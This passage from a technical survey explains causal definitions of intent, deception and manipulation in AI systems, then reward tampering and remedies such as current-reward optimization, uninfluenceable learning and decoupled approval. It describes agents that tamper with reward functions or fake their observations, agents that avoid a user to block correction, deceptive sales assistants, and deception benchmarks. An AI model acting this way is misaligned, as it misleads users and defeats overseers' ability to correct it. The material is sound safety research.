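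A designer who shows that no path runs from posts through opinion to clicks has therefore ruled out intent as well as the incentive. This holds for any policy, however poor, and any reference set, but the theorem covers only diagrams with a single decision. A related theorem is that an agent's decision must be an actual cause of anything the agent intentionally causes, at least in the agent's own model of the world.

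When the path does exist, the two tests can give different results. The incentive test removes an effect from the chosen decision and checks whether utility changes. The intention test adds the effect to an alternative decision and checks whether the alternative then does as well as the chosen one. In the previous section's example, a post both frightens a reader and convinces her of a rumor. Removing either effect alone would not change utility, so neither has an instrumental control incentive by itself. By the intention test, however, the recommender intends both effects, because a neutral post would do just as well if the reader were going to be frightened anyway, or if she were going to believe the rumor anyway.

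A recommender can also have the incentive without the intent. In the earlier variant where polarized readers click on inflammatory posts at a rate of only 0.45, the recommender shows calm posts but still has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. If its readers were guaranteed to stay moderate, inflammatory posts would get a rate of 0.40, which is still worse than the 0.50 of calm ones. In the version with one number per reader, guaranteeing moderation never adds a click on inflammatory posts from any reader, so the recommender does not intend to keep its readers moderate.

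Both tests depend on which variables the modeler uses to represent a person. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with the looping track. If the trolley hitting the man and his death are separate variables, the agent intends only the hit, but if a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death too. Similarly, suppose inflammatory posts make a reader angry, and her anger makes her click and also polarizes her, but the polarization doesn't affect her clicks. If anger and polarization are separate variables, the recommender intends only the anger, but a modeler who used one variable for her state of mind would conclude that it intends both.

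### Reading intent off behavior

A trained system's model of the world is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral definition that doesn't require knowing the system's beliefs or utility function. An observer fixes an outcome in the real environment, using minimal sets of variables and settings as before, and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, the system behaviorally intended the outcome. They prove that this definition agrees with the first for a system that chooses an optimal policy under every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain. The definition also covers many systems that fall well short of that ideal, and Ward and colleagues consider the word "intent" more appropriate the closer a system comes to it.

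To try this on the recommender, an experimenter would give it readers who become polarized whatever they see. If it had been showing inflammatory posts to polarize readers and get more clicks, it would switch to calm posts and gain the extra 0.05, provided it could respond to the change. If its parameters are frozen and it cannot observe its readers' opinions, it will keep showing inflammatory posts, and the test won't show why training led it to them.

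Ward and colleagues apply the definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so collecting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by the definition it had intended to get the coin. A strict test would check every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues call infeasible in practice.

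They also tried the method on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model that newer models have since surpassed. In each demonstration, they compared GPT-4's response to a scenario with its response when some outcome was already certain, and judged whether the meaning had changed. They report individual exchanges but no success rates, so the results illustrate the method without measuring how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

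In one scenario, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. It told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention.

In another scenario, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana." When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If he had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but if he had suggested an apple, it kept hinting. In a further version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey." GPT-4 first steered him toward "monkey" and moved on once he had said it, so getting him to say "monkey" counts as intended too.

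The last demonstration shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognized them all along, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, teaching him might have been intentional. The user's added sentence was supposed to guarantee that he knew how to make C-4, but it could also have changed how GPT-4 understood the situation or which goal it pursued.

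*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes consensus on a formal definition of intent as an open problem, and bases its own approach on plans and persistent goals. A legal definition due to Duff requires only that the agent want an outcome, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) observes that this definition doesn't explicitly require planning. It suggests that a system that learns by trial and error could plausibly desire whatever it gets rewarded for, but concedes that crediting such a system with beliefs may be a stretch. A recommender that only keeps a running average of clicks for each type of post is a borderline case. It has no representation of readers' opinions to plan with, but if readers became polarized anyway and it could learn from the new averages, it would switch to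 calm posts.

### Deception

The earlier diagrams represented a person's belief as a chance node, which presupposes some way of measuring it. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt instead infer belief from behavior. This requires a decision node for the person, which makes the model a structural causal game, a causal game with a function for every node except the decisions. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule set out the 2023 paper's definitions of belief and deception in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026).

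An agent believes a proposition $\phi$ if it acts as though it observes that $\phi$ is true, and would act differently if it observed that $\phi$ was false. For example, suppose the customer from the first section is talking to a sales assistant about a car, and $\phi$ is the proposition that the car is safe. She buys the car, as she would if she had seen proof that it was safe, but she would walk away if she saw proof that it wasn't, so she believes it is safe. If she would buy it either way, we can't tell from her behavior what she believes about its safety. The definition makes no claim about inner mental states, so it can also apply to the sales assistant, even if the assistant is software.

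Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about $\phi$ if

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision,
2. $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false, and
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

Suppose the assistant has seen an inspection report that condemns the brakes, but tells the customer that the car is safe and makes the sale. If she would have bought the car whatever the assistant said, telling her the truth would have served it just as well. The assistant therefore intended the purchase, which meets the first condition. The other conditions also hold, because she has a false belief that the assistant does not share.

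A true statement or a strategic omission can meet the conditions for deception, just as a lie can. An honest mistake does not. If the report had wrongly passed the brakes, and the assistant would have warned the customer about a bad report, then the assistant believed the car was safe and did not deceive the customer. Starace and colleagues distinguish persuasion from deception in the same way. A tutor persuades a student if it acts as though its lesson is true, and deceives her if it promotes the lesson without acting that way. This distinction separates some cases that look identical in an incentive diagram, where both paths run through the person's belief.

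An assistant that calls every car safe without checking would behave the same whether or not it observed that the car was safe, so by the definition it does not believe the car is safe. When the car is dangerous, the assistant meets the third condition and deceives the customer. But Starace and colleagues also restate the conditions for algorithms, and that version requires that the algorithm would behave differently if $\phi$ were true. This assistant would not, so under that version it is not deceptive. The difference could matter in practice, because a system that learns only from sales may well learn to make the same pitch for every car.

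The three conditions also leave out where the false belief came from. Suppose the customer arrives already convinced that the car is safe, and the assistant, having read the bad report, closes the sale with a discount. The assistant intentionally causes her purchase, she believes something false, and the assistant does not believe it. This meets the conditions for deception, although the assistant did not influence her belief. One could defend calling it deception on the grounds of strategic omission, but that is a different wrong from planting the belief.

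Deception requires intent, so the path criterion applies to it. The assistant cannot deceive the customer in this sense unless a path runs from its statement through her decision to the assistant's utility. One proposed remedy is to give the assistant an objective that ignores gains made along that path.

Recent tests of language models measure deception without building a causal model of each conversation. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) examines whether models deceive when nothing in the prompt asks them to, and scores deceptive behavior and deceptive intention separately. Most models showed deceptive tendencies that grew with task complexity, and the two scores rose together.

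*DecepEval* (2026) is closer in design to the causal definitions. It contains 1,532 test instances across 28 professional scenarios, and each comes in a neutral version and a version with an inducement to deceive. The four kinds of inducement are pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict. All the relevant facts are explicit, which helps to distinguish deception from a mistake. The inducements increased deception across the nine frontier models tested and all three families of tasks, even in models that seldom deceived in the neutral versions.

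Comparing the two versions of an instance is a kind of intervention, and the result shows that deception depends on circumstances. To establish intent in Ward and colleagues' sense, one would need another version, in which the model gets what the deception was for whether or not it deceives. If the model then became honest, that would be evidence that it had deceived for that purpose. If it still deceived, one would have to look for another reason, such as a habit picked up in training.

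### Manipulation

A recommender can polarize users without deceiving them. Polarized users may hold false beliefs, but they may also just care more about an issue or dislike the other side more, and preferences are neither true nor false. True statements can also change beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells him about real, recent crashes. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation, which it describes along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

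They analyze incentives using causal influence diagrams and instrumental control incentives. They say an incentive exists whenever the path through the person does, but this is too strong, since the theorem in the previous section shows only that such a path makes an incentive possible. They also argue that a system can manipulate people without an incentive to do so, which a modeler who looks only at the objective would miss. For example, a language model may have learned manipulative behavior from the novels and web pages it was trained to imitate, even if manipulation doesn't further its objective in a particular conversation.

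Requiring intent is meant to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. Suppose a recommender that is still experimenting shows a reader a harmful post at random, and the post happens to increase clicks. The recommender had an incentive to polarize her, but it hardly seems to have manipulated her. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This is more demanding than the guarantee test, and they acknowledge that nobody agrees on how to measure it. Some definitions of manipulation between people don't require an intent to manipulate, only that the manipulator pursues an aim and is reckless about how he achieves it.

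A causal model can express both incentive and intent if the modeler supplies the variables and, for intent, the policy and the reference set. The other two axes need standards that the mathematics does not provide.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. On Carroll and colleagues' account, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. A modeler could add a node for what the reader knows about the recommender and calculate whether the posts would still have polarized her if she had known more. But someone must first decide what she would need to know, which might be that an algorithm chooses her posts, how it chooses them, or how its developers trained it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer fits every context. Awareness is also difficult to measure, because asking people whether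 a system changed their behavior may prompt them to say yes, and even the designers often don't fully understand the system.

Harm seems better suited to a causal model, because one common definition of it is counterfactual. By that definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. A structural causal influence model can calculate the difference if the modeler supplies a node for the reader's welfare and a baseline for comparison. Her original state is a poor baseline here, as it was for impact incentives, because anything significant she learned from the news would count as harm. An alternative is to estimate how she would have changed without the recommender, but it is unclear what "without the recommender" means. She might have seen random posts or posts in order of date, used a competitor's app, or stayed off such platforms altogether. This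 baseline also treats any polarization that would have happened anyway as harmless, which is a political judgment.

Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any system in contact with people influences them, and that some, such as tutoring programs, would be useless if they didn't. A user might also ask her recommender to get her interested in mathematics. The diagram for that recommender would look the same as for one that did it uninvited, unless the modeler included her request.

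## Does optimizing the current reward function remove the incentive to change what people want?

The recommender in the earlier examples gains by polarizing readers because its objective counts the clicks they make after their preferences have changed. One remedy is to judge all the effects of a system's actions, including those that come after a person has changed, by her current preferences. The system then gets no reward for making her easier to please later. Researchers developed this idea for agents that could rewrite their own reward functions, and they can show when it works. Their arguments rely on assumptions that are reasonable for a computer program but much less so for human preferences.

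### A reward function the agent can change

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function calculates that reward from the state of the world. This function is usually a computer program, and people often keep correcting it with feedback, so a capable agent might find a way to alter it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) define reward function tampering as gaining reward by changing the reward function or the human feedback that shapes it. They compare it to a 1950s experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure center of their own brains. The rats kept pressing the button and forgot to eat.

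Their model starts from a Markov decision process, in which each state $S_{t+1}$ depends only on the previous state $S_t$ and the agent's action $A_t$. They add a variable $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force at time $t$, so the agent receives $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. Another variable, $\Theta_*$, represents the reward function the designers intended. The user's corrections can bring $\Theta_t$ closer to $\Theta_*$, but the agent's actions can also change $\Theta_t$.

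The designers want the agent to earn its reward by improving the world, along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. But the agent can also earn reward by changing the reward function, along the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. By the path criterion, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function. The agent would gain nothing by tampering, however, if the function already gave every state the maximum reward.

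Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a small board where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds toward a goal area. One square controls the reward for each rock in the goal area, and another controls the reward for each diamond. Each reward is either +1 or −1, and the agent flips it by stepping on its square. The user stands on a third square. When the agent goes there, the user sets the rewards to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The initial settings reward rocks instead of diamonds.

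A standard agent, which maximizes whatever reward it will receive, sets both rewards to +1 and then collects everything. Nothing in the mathematics of the board defines this as cheating, so the modeler has to specify that two of the squares represent the reward function and that the agent is supposed to leave them alone and not walk around the user.

### Scoring the future with the present function

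At time $k$, a standard agent maximizes the sum of future rewards $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, in which each state is scored by the function in force when it occurs. Current-reward optimization replaces this with

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k),$$

so the function in force now scores every predicted future state. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization and trace it to work by Schmidhuber in 2007 on agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent cannot tamper with $\Theta_k$, because that function was already in place before it acted.

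The agent's objective now changes whenever the reward function does. An agent in the gridworld might push rocks into the goal area for a while, then push them all out again after a correction to its reward function. This problem is called time inconsistency, and an agent can deal with it in two ways.

A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has at the time. The diagram represents it as a series of agents with different objectives, one for each time step. Today's agent can change tomorrow's reward function, which changes tomorrow's action and therefore a later state that today's reward function scores. The path is $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1$, where $R_3^1$ is the reward that the first agent's function gives to the third state.

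A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will use its current reward function to choose all its later actions. If the function changes, the agent adopts the new one, but it never plans for such a change. In the diagram of what it optimizes, no path runs from $\Theta_2$ to any of its rewards.

What each agent has an incentive to do depends on three assumptions, each of which removes arrows from the diagram:

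1. The reward function is *private*. It affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
2. The reward function is *uninformative*. Observing it doesn't help to predict future states once the current state and action are known.
3. The reward function is *state-based*. It scores the state of the world and doesn't care which reward function is in force.

Everitt and colleagues' Claim 2 is that under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent's only possible incentive regarding the reward function is to preserve it. Every path from tomorrow's function to today's objective then runs through tomorrow's action. Since tomorrow's function carries no useful information, today's agent can gain from influencing it only by making tomorrow's agent choose actions that are best by today's function. The agent need not keep the function exactly the same, as long as whatever is best by the new function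 is also best by the old one.

Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive at all to influence the reward function if the function is private and state-based. This claim doesn't need the second assumption because the agent plans as if it would never see the later reward functions, so it cannot plan to learn from them.

In the gridworld, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and the reward squares, and gathers rocks. It does not tamper to get more reward, but it prevents the user from correcting a mistake. The TI-ignoring agent does not avoid the user or touch the reward squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

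The better choice depends on whether designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward function or about an agent that resists correction. The training algorithm may also determine which kind of agent they get. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will then take the actions that look best, may naturally ignore time inconsistency. Some variants of SARSA, which uses the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally consider it.

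### A listener who is about to change her mind

Suppose the reward function represents a person's taste. An agent picks the music for a listener on two evenings, and she values an evening of jazz at 1 and an evening of opera at 0. A friend has invited her to an opera between the two evenings. If she goes, she will come to value opera at 1 and jazz at 0. The agent can block the invitation, but doing so subtracts 0.5 from its score. It plays jazz on the first evening, and on the second it plays whatever she prefers by then. All the numbers are invented. The table shows how each kind of agent scores blocking and not blocking on the first evening.

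| Agent | Block the invitation | Let it through |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| TI-ignoring | 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Standard | 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The TI-considering agent foresees that it would play opera on the second evening, which is worth nothing by her present taste, so it blocks the invitation. The TI-ignoring agent lets the invitation through because it expects to play jazz on the second evening whatever happens. This prediction is wrong, since the agent will adopt her new taste and play opera, but the error removes its incentive to interfere.

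The standard agent also lets the invitation through, because it scores the opera by the taste she will have then. On these numbers, the TI-considering agent interferes with her and the standard agent does not. But the standard agent has an incentive to change her taste when one taste is easier to satisfy than another. If opera fans valued an evening of opera at 3, it would expect a total reward of 4 if her taste changed and only 2 if it did not. If the friend did not invite her, the agent would be willing to give up almost 2 units of reward to arrange an invitation. Neither kind of current-reward agent would give up any, since an evening of opera is still worth 0 by her present taste.

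Current-reward optimization removes the incentive to give people preferences that yield more reward, but its TI-considering version adds an incentive to stop people from changing their minds. The TI-ignoring version seems to avoid both problems, though only if the listener's taste is private and state-based.

### When the reward function is in someone's head

People act on their preferences, so a person's preferences are not private in the sense of the first assumption. Suppose the listener picks the music herself on the second evening. If she has come to prefer opera, she will play it, so the TI-ignoring agent cannot assume that it will choose jazz. It now scores letting the invitation through at 1 + 0 = 1 and blocking it at 1.5, so it blocks. The state includes what she is listening to, so the diagram gains the arrow $\Theta_2 \to S_3$, which completes a path from the agent's action through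 her taste to its reward.

The agent may block the invitation even if she is not certain to pick the music. Suppose she picks it on the second evening with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent does. The TI-ignoring agent then scores letting the invitation through at $2 - p$ and blocking it at $2 - c$, where $c$ is the reward lost by blocking, so it blocks whenever $p$ is greater than $c$. If $c$ is 0.5, she would have to pick the music more than half the time. But hiding a message takes software little effort, and if $c$ is 0.05, any probability above one in twenty is enough. With many evenings ahead, the threshold falls further, because the agent loses $c$ only once and expects the benefit every evening.

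If the reward function is a model of the listener's taste, stored on a server, it may well be private, meaning that it affects nothing except the agent. But then Claim 3 applies only to the model, and the listener's own taste needs a separate node. If she chooses some of her music, a path still runs from the agent's action through her taste and her choices to the reward, even though the model's current parameters calculate that reward. The agent has no incentive to corrupt the model but may have one to change her taste. A diagram that includes only the model will not show this second incentive.

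The other two assumptions are also doubtful for people. What someone wants often reflects what she knows. If a listener suddenly asks for quiet music, a neighbor may have complained, so her request helps the agent predict how the evening will go. A TI-considering agent could therefore have a reason to provoke changes in her preferences to see how she reacts. A TI-ignoring agent does not have this reason, because it never plans to use such information.

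People also have preferences about their own preferences, so their reward functions are not purely state-based. Suppose the listener thinks of herself as a jazz person and values remaining one at 0.6. The agent again picks the music, but the TI-ignoring version now scores blocking the invitation at 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 and letting it through at 2, so it blocks the invitation. She might approve of the result, but she probably wouldn't approve of an agent that reads her mail and hides an invitation from her.

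Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may often hold only partly, and they recommend judging case by case how badly the assumptions fail and what follows. Their analysis also assumes that the intended task stays fixed, so any later change to the reward function either corrects it or corrupts it, but the listener's new taste for opera does neither.

### Learning what someone wants without steering it

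The TI-ignoring agent never prepares for a correction, so it might start work that it will predictably have to undo. An alternative is to make the agent uncertain about its objective and let it learn what the objective is. In uninfluenceable learning, the agent learns a reward function in a way that prevents its actions from shifting what it expects to learn.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the term more strictly. The reward function has to depend only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent discovers but doesn't create. After a complete history $h$ of actions and observations, the probability that $R$ is the right reward function must have the form

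$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Before acting, the agent can average this over all the histories that a policy might produce. Its later beliefs about the environment must average out to its present ones, so the result is $\sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu) P(\mu)$, which does not depend on the policy. The agent can therefore change how soon it learns, but it cannot expect its learning to favor one reward function over another. Armstrong and colleagues call a process unriggable if its expected reward function does not depend on the policy, whether or not the process meets the stricter definition.

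The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. A child whose reward function favors banking gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, and a child whose reward function favors medicine gets 1 for becoming a doctor. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, asking either one only reveals what that answer is, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor," the child chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

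In an intermediate case, each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. Both answers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor," the learned function still depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the environment determines it.

In a chess example, a coin toss decides which color an agent will play, and the agent gets a reward if that color wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward when its opponent wins. Each function still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

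Armstrong and colleagues also used Q-learning to train agents on a small board with the two parents, a pile of money, and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and an agent that had asked neither parent treated both careers as equally likely to be right. When both parents would have said "doctor," the ordinary agent learned to go straight for the money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own reward function, but −0.1 by the one it would have learned by asking. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The ordinary agent's behavior resembles the TI-considering agent's detour around the user, although here the agent avoids learning the parents' answers instead of protecting a reward function it already has.

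#### Two ways to build it

Everitt and colleagues describe two constructions. In the first, direct learning, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ and treats everything the user says or does as evidence about it. If the agent knows it has corrupted the evidence, it has no reason to trust it. Direct learning requires a model of how people's behavior reflects their preferences, which the designer has to supply because the agent never observes $\Theta_*$. If the model treats a flattered user's praise as sincere, the agent may misjudge $\Theta_*$, even though it did not expect the flattery to change its conclusions.

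The other construction has the agent maximize a counterfactual reward function, the one that would have resulted if it had followed some harmless fixed policy instead. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with an instruction in an envelope. An agent told to maximize whatever reward someone writes there in an hour can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximize what someone would have written had nobody switched it on.

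For the listener, a natural harmless policy is to leave her mail alone. She would then have come to prefer opera, so the counterfactual agent scores the second evening by that taste. Letting the invitation through is worth 2 and blocking it is worth 1.5, so the agent lets it through. But with the same method, the agent could ignore a change she values. If it recommended music that gave her a love of blues she would never have found otherwise, it would still score her evenings as if she preferred opera. More generally, Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent may disregard a real correction that would not have occurred under the harmless policy.

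Counterfactual learning relies on the same three assumptions, including privacy. If the blues fan picks some of her own music, the agent can gain by turning her into the opera fan she would have been. For direct learning, the privacy assumption is that the user's feedback affects the world only through the agent. A public review or a complaint to a friend would violate it.

#### The incentive to find out more

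Even when the assumptions hold, both constructions leave an incentive to extract information. The user's feedback can affect the agent's reward only by changing what the agent does next, so the agent has a reason to make the feedback more informative but not to push it in a particular direction. In the gridworld, the direct learner goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy.

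How far an agent would go to learn a person's preferences depends on how much reward it expects to gain from knowing them. Suppose it doesn't know whether a listener prefers jazz or opera, considers both equally likely, and gets a reward of 1 for each evening it plays the right one. Guessing earns an average of 0.5 an evening, so over 100 evenings a reliable answer would add 50. The agent would put up with a good deal of inconvenience for that, and it wouldn't be deterred by any inconvenience to the listener that its reward doesn't count. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences.

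Uninfluenceable learning also requires designers to settle much of the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that the agent learns uninfluenceably but ignores future changes to the learning process when planning. If the learning went wrong, users could freeze the reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist. This helps with bad code, but it doesn't restore privacy when people act on their own changing tastes.

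### Tampering with what the evaluator sees

An agent can corrupt the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. In a second gridworld from Everitt and colleagues, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's field of view when it observes the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, and it gets the most reward by covering the whole view with them and walking to the goal. If the evaluator is a person, this corresponds to a misleading report that makes poor work look good.

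One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's belief about the world instead of the raw picture. An agent that knows it has taped a photograph over the lens still believes the goal area is empty, so it gets no reward for the fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-ignoring agent of this kind has no incentive to influence its predictive model if the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

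But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and those beliefs have to track whether the task is done. Otherwise the agent might get reward for beliefs that the function interprets wrongly. A human evaluator would need to read the beliefs herself or trust a tool that does. Another proposal, decoupled approval, keeps the evaluator's view the same but changes which action she judges.

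### Are today's preferences a neutral standard?

Even if all these techniques worked as designed, someone would still have to decide which of a person's preferences the agent should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. An agent that serves her current preferences has to order the food, while one that serves her original preferences has to refuse.

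Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has a state $s$ of the world and a cognitive state $\theta$ of the person. The cognitive state includes whatever affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both states, according to a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can evaluate any action, including actions taken when the person is in a different cognitive state. The model is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by all the reward functions she could come to have.

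In the main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Before he is influenced, Bob scores each exposure at −100 and each step without one at 10. After he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100 and −100. A system that adds up his evaluations as he makes them loses 100 on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one. Over $H$ steps, its total is $100(H-1) - 100$ if it influences him and $10H$ if it leaves him alone, so influencing him gives the higher total when $H$ is at least 3.

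If Bob's initial objection were stronger, influencing him would still become optimal, but only over a longer horizon. If he scored the first exposure at −1,000, influencing him would be optimal for horizons of 13 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for permanent changes in a person. If the average reward available after the change exceeds the best average without it by some margin, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon.

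A defender of this objective could say that Bob should scale his initial objection to the length of the horizon. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then inflate his scores too, and so on without end. The argument also assumes that scores from a person's different selves are comparable, which philosophers dispute.

A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man named Derek who longs to be a poet. He does nothing about it by himself, but an assistant could motivate him. Once he became a poet, he would hate it. The table shows how eight possible objectives apply to the two men when Bob has not yet been influenced and Derek still wants to be a poet.

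| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence Bob? | Make Derek a poet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes | No |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person he would have been without the system | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves his development unchanged | No | No |
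| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All versions, each compared with inaction | No | No |

Carroll and colleagues classify the work of Everitt and colleagues as optimizing initial reward. They accept that this removes the direct incentive to change the reward function, but show that serving a person's initial preferences can still change that person a great deal. Derek's assistant pushes him toward poetry because his initial preferences favor it, and the misery he then feels, at −10 per step, doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive to influence someone resembles Carey's impact incentive with inaction as the baseline, so it also covers side effects.

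The comparison is a little unfair to the TI-ignoring agent, which adopts new preferences as they appear. It would stop encouraging Derek once his dislike of poetry became the current reward function, while an initial-reward agent would never stop. But updating doesn't help with lock-in, where a system keeps someone's preferences from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives. The system shows him more conspiracy theories because he currently prefers them, and these keep him a conspiracy theorist, so he still prefers them each time the system checks.

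Carroll and colleagues also describe a case of lock-in similar to the jazz listener's. In a cooperative cooking game, a human player enjoys delivering plates and is indifferent to handling onions, but doing either task makes her like it more. A robot that serves her initial preferences has an incentive to stop her from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise the team's score. If she handled one onion, she would start to enjoy the task and spend less time on plates.

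Carroll and colleagues argue that a better formula would not pick out the right version of a person. Their third example is Diana, who is slumped on the couch with her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents while tired but welcomes once energized. Her example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would say the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. A designer could add more detail to the model, but someone would have to decide which details matter.

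These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers, including how strongly each person objects. The examples show that each objective can fail or become too cautious, which refutes any claim that one of them is safe in general, but they don't show how often real systems would go wrong. The match between the objectives and existing training methods also depends on simplifications. For example, Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of language models on human ratings to final reward, because raters judge a response after it has affected them.

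The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is their own attempt to avoid choosing between versions of a person. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

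From the policies that pass, it selects one that cannot be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. For Bob and Diana, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a result may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

The jazz listener fares better. Suppose the agent picks the music on both evenings and inaction means silence, which is worth 0 to her under either taste. Suppose also that blocking the invitation lowers the value under both tastes. Blocking it and playing jazz twice is worth −0.5 to the opera fan she might have become, so it fails the test. Blocking it and playing one evening of each passes, but doing the same without blocking is better under both tastes. Under ParetoUD, the agent therefore never blocks the invitation. However, it could still play jazz on both evenings after she had come to love opera, because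 that is worth no less than silence under her new taste.

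## Does decoupled approval remove the incentive to sway the evaluator?

An assistant that learns from its user's ratings might learn to make her rate more generously. Current-reward optimization addresses this by fixing which reward function counts. Decoupled approval leaves the user open to influence but changes which action gets credit for her score. It trains the system on her approval of a query action, which the system samples independently of the action it takes. Flattering her may still raise her score, but that score will often be for a different action.

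### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, analyze the method using a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the agent learns by asking questions, and its actions can distort the answers. In state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and sends the user a query $k$. Her undistorted answer would be $\delta(s, k)$. The action moves the world to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives

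$$\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s, k)),$$

where $c$ is the corruption function. The agent's action affects $c$ through the new state, which might be one where the user has just been flattered.

With approval feedback, the query is an action, and $\delta(s, k)$ measures how much the user approves of taking $k$ in state $s$. She gives higher scores to actions she prefers. Her score should already reflect an action's long-term consequences, so the agent can be short-sighted and pick the action with the highest expected approval now. This assumes she can predict those consequences well enough to judge the action.

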